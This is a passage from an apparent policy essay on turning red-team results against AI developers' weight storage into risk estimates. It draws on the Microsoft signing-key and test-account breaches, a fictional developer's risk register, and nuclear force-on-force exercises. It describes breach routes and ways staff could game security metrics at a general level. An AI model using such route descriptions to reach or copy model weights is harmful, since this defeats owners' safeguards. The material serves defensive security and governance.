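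Later research has improved the mathematics more than the data. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* (Zieger et al., 2018) identifies several mathematical and methodological shortcomings in the original model and replaces its skill levels with a continuous scale. It reports more realistic predictions using a national computer emergency team's database of flaws, which doesn't record how long real intruders took.

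*Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control* covers only attacks that use publicly listed flaws, so it excludes zero-days. *A Model-Based Time-to-Compromise Estimator to Assess the Security Posture of Vulnerable Networks* (2019) includes zero-days, different skill levels and the connections between machines. It uses Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation many times with randomly varied inputs, to show how uncertain the answer is. Its stated purpose is to compare networks, which is more realistic than predicting how many days a particular state would need to break in, because some errors in the inputs affect all the networks alike.

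### Do test results predict breaches?

The calculations would be better supported if someone had compared test results with what real attackers later achieved. No published study appears to follow a group of organisations from their red-team results to their later breaches. Such a study would be hard to do well, even for a regulator like the Bank of England, which sees the results of many tests.

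One problem is the small number of frontier AI developers. If 10 percent of organisations with a clean test and 20 percent of those with a bad one suffered a serious breach, a study would need about 200 organisations in each group, far more than exist, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Repairs made after a test make it harder to determine how well test results predict theft. An organisation that does badly in a test may fix its flaws and then avoid a breach. Across many such organisations, bad results would seem to predict safety, even though each result was accurate at the time of the test. To correct for this, researchers would need to know which flaws were still open when the real attack came. They would also need a record of every breach, including those the victims never noticed.

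### A stolen signing key

Without a proper study, individual intrusions can still show how conclusions drawn from testing might be wrong. Microsoft is a useful example because it has long run its own red teams, and state hacking groups broke into it twice in quick succession.

The first intrusion involved a signing key. When someone logs in to a cloud service, the service issues a token, a small piece of data signed with a secret key, which then proves who the user is. Anyone who has the key can forge tokens. In May and June 2023, a group called Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, used a Microsoft key from 2016 to read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024),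 the result of a US government inquiry, describes several failures that made this possible:

- Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand, and stopped doing so altogether in 2021 after the procedure led to a major outage. It had no alarm for old keys, so the 2016 key still worked.
- The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. A flaw in the way Microsoft checked tokens let it open company and government mailboxes too.
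- Microsoft's systems accepted tokens that Microsoft had never issued. Google, by contrast, recorded as many of its credentials as possible in a database when it issued them, so that it could recognise a forgery.

Together, the key and the flaw gave the group access to essentially any mailbox on Microsoft's Exchange Online. The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert its staff had written and detailed logs that Microsoft sold as a premium service. Microsoft then investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, but nine months later it still didn't know how or when the theft had happened.

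There seems to be no public record of whether Microsoft's red teams had attacked the signing system before the intrusion, so the case cannot show whether test results are predictive. The teams may have tried and failed, in which case a breach followed a clean test, or they may have found the flaw and nobody fixed it, in which case the test correctly predicted the breach. The case does show that having red teams is not enough to keep a state out.

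The intrusion also illustrates why an attacker's rate of success can jump. CISA later tried to recreate the attack but could not forge the token because it did not have the key. More person-weeks of testing without the key would probably have made little difference, whereas someone with the key could get in almost at once. A test that gave testers the key at the start could have revealed within days that a consumer key opened government mail. An AI developer could run the same kind of test by giving its testers an old storage key and checking what it still opens.

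CISA's attempt is slight evidence that a simulation can match a real attack. Using tokens it had generated legitimately, CISA copied how the group took email from mailboxes. Investigators later examined the group's tools and found that CISA had reproduced everything accurately except the forgery. CISA concluded that the attackers could not have avoided leaving entries in the mailbox log, so defenders with that log could detect a similar attack. But CISA already knew the attackers' method, and predicting it beforehand would have been much harder.

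The theft of the key also shows how a study of breaches could miss thefts that haven't been discovered. Storm-0558 entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through the compromised device of an engineer at a company Microsoft had bought. Microsoft thinks the two intrusions are probably connected but has no direct evidence. If they are, a researcher checking on Microsoft in 2022 would have recorded the key as safe when the group had already taken it. Such a study could miss a theft of weights in the same way.

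### An old test account

In the second intrusion, the Russian state group Midnight Blizzard used a much simpler method to get into an old test account at Microsoft. Starting in late November 2023, it used a password spray, which means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. Microsoft (2024) reports that the group then used the account's permissions to read a very small percentage of corporate email accounts. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024, about six weeks after it began. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft disclosed in March that the group had also reached source code and internal systems.

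Microsoft says in *Midnight Blizzard* (2024) that its policy would require multi-factor authentication if the same team set up such an account today. That suggests the rules had improved while an old exception stayed in place. A test of newly created accounts would have found the rule working, and a test that left out old or non-production systems would have missed the account.

Almost any competent red team could have tried this method, so the second intrusion gives more reason than the first to think that testing helps. States do not always need secret techniques, and an ordinary team can remove some of the routes they would otherwise use. In the illustration of five related tests, the old account was an ordinary route and the signing key was an extraordinary one. Nobody knows how a real developer's routes divide between these two kinds, and the 69 percent in the illustration depends heavily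 on its even split between them.

The two cases do not give a base rate for state attacks on companies with red teams, because attacks that Microsoft stopped would probably not have led to a government inquiry.

### Finding flaws without estimating the risk

A security engineer might object that calculating probabilities misses the purpose of red teaming, which is to find flaws so that staff can fix them. Fixing a flaw makes the weights safer even if no one can calculate by how much. On this view, asking for a probability is a mistake because it encourages developers to aim for tests that find nothing, when tests that find flaws are more useful.

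Probability theory partly supports this reply. Suppose that the number of routes to the weights follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counting independent events, with an average of 1.6. The chance that at least one route exists is then 80 percent. If the testers have a 30 percent chance of finding each route, and staff close every route they find, the chance that at least one remains is 68 percent, whether the testers found three routes or none. A developer that closes every route found after a bad result would therefore be no worse off than one whose test was clean. With testers who find 90 percent of the routes, the chance would be 15 percent in either case.

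In practice, a bad result should still cause some concern after the repairs, since it may reflect careless engineering that has left other flaws. Repairs can also fail, as CISA's and OpenAI's cases showed. But the calculation is a good reason not to punish a developer merely because its testers got in.

The number of repairs is a poor substitute for an estimate of risk. In a case study, McQueen and colleagues compared a control system before and after security improvements that removed 86 percent of its known flaws. But the attacker's easiest path ran through a component that had lost 42 percent of its flaws, and the estimated time to compromise that component rose by only 13 to 30 percent.

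Some decisions also require at least a rough estimate, such as whether a developer should train a more dangerous model before its storage is more secure, or isolate the weights even though this would slow research. If the developer goes ahead because a red team failed, it has assumed that the team would probably have succeeded against weak defences. Writing that assumption down as a percentage, with reasons, would let a board member or an outside reviewer challenge it. If the team had only a 30 percent chance of succeeding against weak defences, its failure is a weak reason to go ahead, and the developer may do better to spend its next testing budget on a stronger team or on a test that starts much closer to the weights.

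## Turning test results into a risk indicator

Companies usually track their main risks in a risk register, which lists each risk's owner, status and next step. An AI developer can add weight theft to its register and base the status on the result of its latest simulated attack. The owner then decides how to respond to a bad result, and a good result stops counting once it is out of date.

NIST's *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024) includes a template for recording any measure, with fields for its goal, scope, formula, target, date, data source and the people responsible. Scope and date are the most important fields for red-team results, which are easy to misread without them.

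### A complete entry

Larkfield, a fictional AI developer, hired a red team in the spring of 2026. On 1 October, its register contained this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | An outside group or a dishonest employee steals the weights of Larkfield's best model |
| Test dates | 2 March to 22 May 2026 (60 working days) |
| Attacker class simulated | OC3, a crime syndicate |
| Effort | 300 person-days by five people; no AI agents |
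| Starting access | None until day 20; an ordinary engineer's laptop from day 21 |
| Furthest stage from outside | No access to the internal network |
| Furthest stage from the laptop | Read the marker file beside the weights on day 43 (29 April) |
| Detection before the goal | No. A tool raised an alert on day 38, but nobody read it; defenders cut the testers off on day 46 (4 May) |
| Attack vectors excluded | 12 of the 24 that Larkfield considers realistic for OC3, including bribery, break-ins and attacks through suppliers |
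| Systems excluded | Copies of the weights on a cloud company's machines |
| Copying the weights out | Not tested |
| Major changes since | Weights moved to a new storage system on 10 August |
| Latest retest | 15 September: route to the weights still open |
| Owner, collector, reader | Head of security, internal audit, board's risk committee |
| Status | Red |

The entry has separate lines for the two starting points because they lead to different conclusions. The outer defences held for four weeks, but someone with an engineer's laptop could read the weights after 23 working days. The testers also put in less than half the effort of the attacker they imitated, a team of ten working for three months, or about 650 person-days.

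Larkfield limits traffic leaving its research cluster to 10 megabits per second. At that rate, an intruder could have sent out 540 gigabytes in the five days before defenders acted. That is more than four times 125 gigabytes, the portion of a two-terabyte model that might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. But the test did not include exfiltration, so Larkfield doesn't know whether the limit works.

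Internal audit fills in the entry because Schroeder and colleagues recommend that, where possible, different people collect and own the data. Otherwise, the head of security would be describing their own work in the register.

### Who acts, and by when

Larkfield set its thresholds before the test, so the results could not influence them. The values are illustrative. If more than one colour applies, the entry takes the worst.

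| Result | Colour | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers can read the weights before any defender acts | Red | The control team tells the chief executive and the board, which restricts access to the weights or accepts the risk for a fixed period | Tell the board the same day; decide within three days |
| Testers can read the weights although defenders have responded | Red | The chief executive orders temporary protections | One day |
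| Defenders take over 28 hours to cut off testers on the research cluster | Red | The chief executive approves a plan for faster response | One week |
| Defenders take 14 to 28 hours | Amber | The head of security retrains staff or adjusts the alarms | 30 days |
| The test excludes a third or more of the realistic attack vectors, or uses less than half the attacker's effort | Amber at best | The board's risk committee orders a further test | 90 days |
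| A clean result has expired | Amber at best | The head of security starts a new test | 60 days |

The 28-hour limit is the time an intruder would need to send out 125 gigabytes at 10 megabits per second. Amber starts at half that time to leave some margin. A developer that allowed one gigabit per second would have to respond within 17 minutes.

If Larkfield's testers had failed to reach the weights, the entry would still have been amber at best, because the test excluded half of the realistic attack routes. A failed attempt provides no evidence about the excluded routes, and if the testers had little chance of success, it hardly lowers the estimated risk on the routes they were allowed to try.

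Telling the board at once could spoil a covert test, so Larkfield limits the first call to the chief executive and board members who have agreed to keep the test secret from the defenders. If the route is too dangerous to leave open, staff can close it and let the testers continue as though it were still open, as British banks do with flaws found before an attack.

The board needs practical options when it is notified. It could delete unnecessary copies of the weights, suspend the accounts along the attack route, or postpone moving a more capable model onto the same storage. It could also accept the risk until a set date, in which case the entry stays red and records who accepted the risk.

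### When a result expires

Schroeder and colleagues include the time of measurement in their template partly so that readers can identify expired data. Larkfield lets a clean result count for six months. At the rate AISI estimated, the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete would more than double in that time.

A major change ends the period early. Larkfield's list of major changes includes new storage, a new cloud provider, new software for administering machines and any change in who can log in to systems that hold weights. Without such a list, staff would have to decide after each change whether it required a new test, and they would probably be reluctant to say yes.

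Bad results, unlike good ones, don't expire. Larkfield moved its weights to new storage in August, but under its rules the entry from the spring test stays red until testers have tried the old route against the new system and failed. A manager could have argued that the spring test no longer applied, but an intruder who knows one way in will try it again after a move.

### Scores and counts

Colours and scores are convenient for a board but lose information. Schroeder and colleagues do not count them as measurements, because a "level 3" stands for a set of qualities rather than a quantity. Averaging such scores can be badly misleading. If Larkfield scored 5 out of 5 for its outer defences, 5 for patching and 1 for the protection around its weights, its average would be a respectable 3.7, even though anyone with an engineer's laptop could reach the weights. The register therefore uses the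 worst colour and shows the test results behind it.

The number of known vulnerabilities depends on how hard people looked and, Schroeder and colleagues warn, depends heavily on the quality of their work. A weak team might find three flaws where a good one finds 30. The count also doesn't reflect severity, since three flaws that together form a route to the weights are worse than 30 that don't.

Recent figures from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inspects security at nuclear power plants and stages mock attacks on them, illustrate the problem. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, inspections produced 64 findings in 2025, 48 percent fewer than in 2024. That year, the number of mock attacks that the plants failed to stop rose from zero to two.

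The NRC attributes much of the fall to fewer findings in cybersecurity, access control and equipment maintenance, but also to a change in how it inspects. From June 2025, it told inspectors to do only the minimum number of checks each procedure requires, unless a plant performed badly. It also carried out 10 percent fewer inspections, partly because of a government shutdown. Because of these changes, the count alone does not show how much the plants improved.

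### 90 percent closed, and the route still open

Larkfield's testers reported 20 findings, and staff had closed the tickets for 18 of them by 1 October. A monthly report that gave only the 90 percent closure rate would make the work look nearly done.

| Severity | Found | Tickets closed | Passed a retest | Oldest without a passed retest | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical: part of a route to the weights | 3 | 2 | 0 | 155 days | 7 days |
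| High | 5 | 4 | 3 | 148 days | 30 days |
| Medium or low | 12 | 12 | 6 | 190 days | 180 days |
| All | 20 | 18 (90%) | 9 (45%) | | |

The three critical findings formed the testers' route:

- A shared folder that any engineer could open contained a private key for the research cluster. Staff deleted the file and closed the ticket. But nobody removed the key from the cluster's list of accepted keys, so the testers' copy still worked.
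- The cluster accepted logins from the office network. Management accepted this risk because researchers need to work from their desks, and the system counted the ticket as closed.
- A service account, which a program rather than a person uses, could read every copy of the weights. The ticket is still open because replacing the account would interrupt training. When the weights moved in August, staff gave the account the same permissions on the new storage.

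In September, two testers repeated the route in a morning and read a new marker file. Staff had worked on 18 findings without making this theft any harder.

Breaking any one of the three links would have blocked this route. Removing the key from the cluster's list takes minutes, so Larkfield should do that first. But staff searched for similar keys and found six more in other folders, any of which might reopen the route. Limiting the service account takes longer but would protect the weights even from an intruder with a valid key.

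The average repair time would not have exposed the problem either, although Schroeder and colleagues note that it is more informative than the number of vulnerabilities an organisation fixed in a year. Suppose Larkfield closed the 12 lesser findings in 5 days each and the other five it claimed to have fixed in 20 days each. The average is about 9 days, which looks good because it leaves out the open tickets and counts the useless repair of the key. Larkfield therefore reports the age of the oldest finding at each severity level, and treats a finding as open until its repair passes a retest. At the Pentagon programme that had corrected only 1 of 20 known flaws, this measure would have kept rising while the other flaws stayed open.

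Accepted risks need their own line. Some are reasonable, since researchers have to reach the cluster, but an accepted weakness is as useful to an intruder as one that nobody has looked at. For each accepted risk, Larkfield records the reason, who agreed to it and when the acceptance ends. Only the board can accept a weakness on a route to the weights, because otherwise the head of security could remove a critical finding from the total just by signing it off.

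The six other keys count toward a different measure, the number of places where a repaired weakness turns up again. One stray key may be one person's mistake, but seven suggest that engineers have no convenient way to store keys safely. If so, deleting them all would help only until the engineers made new ones. Larkfield asks each new red team to look for every old weakness in places where no earlier team found it.

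An accurate register would also help a thief, because it describes an open route to the weights. Larkfield gives most board members the colours, ages and deadlines, and restricts the technical details to people who need them to make repairs.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The NRC's "force-on-force" exercises are a precedent for a regulator acting on the outcome of a simulated attack. Mock attackers with laser equipment and blank-firing weapons try to reach enough of a nuclear plant's safety equipment that real attackers could seriously damage the reactor core or spent fuel. A separate shift of guards tries to stop them while the normal shift protects the plant. The attackers' numbers, equipment and tactics come from the "design-basis threat", the NRC's description of the attack a plant must be able to withstand.

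US law requires these exercises at least every three years and requires the NRC to reduce conflicts of interest that could affect the results. In the NRC's 2025 version, inspectors spent a week at each site studying the defences and writing scenarios, with advice from active-duty special operations troops. The inspectors returned two weeks later for the mock attacks, normally two per site.

The NRC places each exercise in one of four categories. Its results for 2023 and 2025 were:

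| Category | What happened at the plant | 2023 | 2025 | Possible equivalent for weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | Guards protected the target equipment | 33 | 30 | Defenders stop the testers before they can read the weights |
| Marginal | Attackers destroyed some of the equipment but not all of it | 0 | 1 | Testers copy encrypted weights but not the key |
| Ineffective | Attackers destroyed all of it | 1 | 2 | Testers can read the weights |
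| Indeterminate | Something distorted the exercise too much to judge it | 1 | 0 | Defenders learn of the test, or an AI tester refuses to attack |

The NRC also cancelled three exercises in 2025, two because of bad weather and one because of the shutdown, and reported them separately. An indeterminate category would help an AI developer too, because it keeps spoiled tests from counting as successes.

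After an ineffective exercise, the plant must put temporary protections in place where needed while it works on a permanent repair. According to the NRC staff's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program Including the Force-on-Force Inspection* (2026), the failure also becomes an official finding, which the plant must enter in its repair-tracking system. The NRC grades findings as green, white, yellow or red, and serious or repeated problems can lead to extra inspections and eventually a shutdown order.

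None of the recent failures reached that point. The NRC graded all eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025 green, which means "very low" significance. After a green finding, the NRC takes no further action once the plant has corrected the problem.

This grading seems too lenient, because an ineffective exercise means that attackers of the kind the plant must withstand could have destroyed everything they were targeting. There are reasons for leniency, since time-outs and simulated explosions can distort an exercise, and a plant that feared closure might dispute every scenario more strongly. But anyone reading only the colours could not tell a failed defence from a paperwork error. Larkfield avoids this problem by separating the colour from the penalty. A test that yields readable weights turns the entry red and leads to an urgent repair rather than a punishment.

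The exercises seem to have coincided with better security. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, reports that by 1998 an earlier version of the exercises had tested 57 plants, and 27 had failed to stop the attackers. Lyman, a long-standing critic of the NRC who works at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, puts the current failure rate at 5 to 10 percent of plants a year. With about 18 sites inspected a year, eight failures in eight years would be about 6 percent. The NRC recorded no failures in 2020 or 2024.

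The results from the two periods are not directly comparable. The NRC assumed a larger attacking force after 11 September 2001, which makes the improvement more impressive. But in the 1990s the NRC provided the mock attackers itself, whereas two industry-managed teams now fill that role. One team belongs to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, although NRC inspectors and military advisers supervise both.

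### From running the test to watching it

The NRC plans to stop running the exercises after the current cycle ends in 2028. It will instead watch one exercise that each plant conducts for itself. Industry had asked for an end to NRC-led exercises in 2025, and an executive order by President Trump had told the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens.

NRC staff had proposed something milder in February 2026. The plant could write the detailed scenario, but the NRC would still choose the targets and routes, approve the scenario and evaluate two exercises. Staff argued against relying on one exercise because it might end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack. They also wanted to stop treating a failed exercise as a finding in itself and to drop the words "effective" and "ineffective", which they said had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios.

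Staff acknowledged that these changes could make plants seem less accountable and the tests less independent. In a background paper, the NRC lists its three main safeguards against conflicts of interest: independent mock attackers, standard equipment, and scenarios that the NRC writes. It uses none of these when it observes a plant's own exercise, so under current practice the change would remove all three. The NRC is still working out how the new system will operate and could add some of them.

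Lyman doubts that the new arrangement is legal and thinks it gives plants too many ways to help their own guards win. The NRC replied that concerns about conflicts of interest will shrink considerably once the exercises are used for training rather than graded pass or fail, according to the Turkish news outlet Habertürk (*ABD’de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*).

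The NRC has a point, since a plant with less to lose has less reason to cheat. But the exercise would then provide less evidence about whether the plant could stop an attack, and the plant would still prefer a result that did not require expensive repairs. The NRC's own background paper says that its exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors cannot easily see in a plant's written plans. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, that "self-inspections" had overlooked safety problems before the Fukushima meltdown in Japan.

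AI developers already organise their own tests, which is the arrangement the NRC is moving towards. They have even less supervision than that arrangement would provide, because no regulator watches the tests.

### Easy ways to a green entry

A developer could turn its register entry green without making the weights safer. Larkfield's head of security could try any of these before the next test:

- **Narrow the scope.** Excluding the research cluster would remove the route that worked. NRC staff plan something similar when they propose to stop testing certain tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, though other inspections would still look for those weaknesses. Larkfield's limit on exclusions helps, but one excluded system can matter more than ten vectors, so the reviewer has to read the list as well as count it.
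- **Hire weak testers.** The banking rules on experience and references exclude the least qualified teams. Larkfield also has each team attack a copy of its storage with planted weaknesses, and records how many it finds.
- **Warn the defenders.** The plants in the 1990s had strengthened their security before the exercises, and nearly half still failed. Larkfield sends harmless fake alerts at random times all year. If staff respond in ten minutes during the test and nine hours in other months, they probably knew about the test.
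- **Rehearse the scenario.** The US Department of Energy, which tests its own nuclear sites, picks from a catalogue of scenarios that each site's staff have written. Defenders who knew the catalogue could practise every attack in it. Repeating an old attack is a good way to check a repair, but it shouldn't count as a new clean test.

Staff can manipulate the repair figures just as easily. Splitting one closed minor finding into ten tickets would raise Larkfield's closed share from 90 to 93 percent. Relabeling a critical finding as medium would give staff almost six more months to fix it. To prevent this, Larkfield has the testers number and grade the findings, and the outside reviewer must approve any change.

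The head of security should not set the test's scope, because the test measures their work. At Larkfield, the board's risk committee sets the scope with an outside reviewer experienced in breaking into large networks. The security team lists every place that holds a copy of the weights, and the testers can propose additions. The reviewer then chooses the targets, the starting access and at least one scenario that nobody at the company except the control team sees in advance.

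The security team needs a chance to object, because it knows which systems a careless test could break. Nuclear plants have a similar right to challenge scenarios they consider unrealistic or beyond the design-basis threat. The nuclear industry has also asked for a scoring system that would cap how complex a scenario can be, and NRC staff plan to evaluate one that the industry developed. A cap can stop testers from inventing an impossible attacker, but if the defenders set it, it can also exclude attacks that would succeed. At Larkfield, the security team can request changes only on safety grounds, the reviewer decides, and anything removed goes into the register as excluded.

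Larkfield also does not base bonuses on the entry's colour. It judges the head of security on whether critical repairs pass a retest within seven days, which gives the security team a reason to want testers who find the route.
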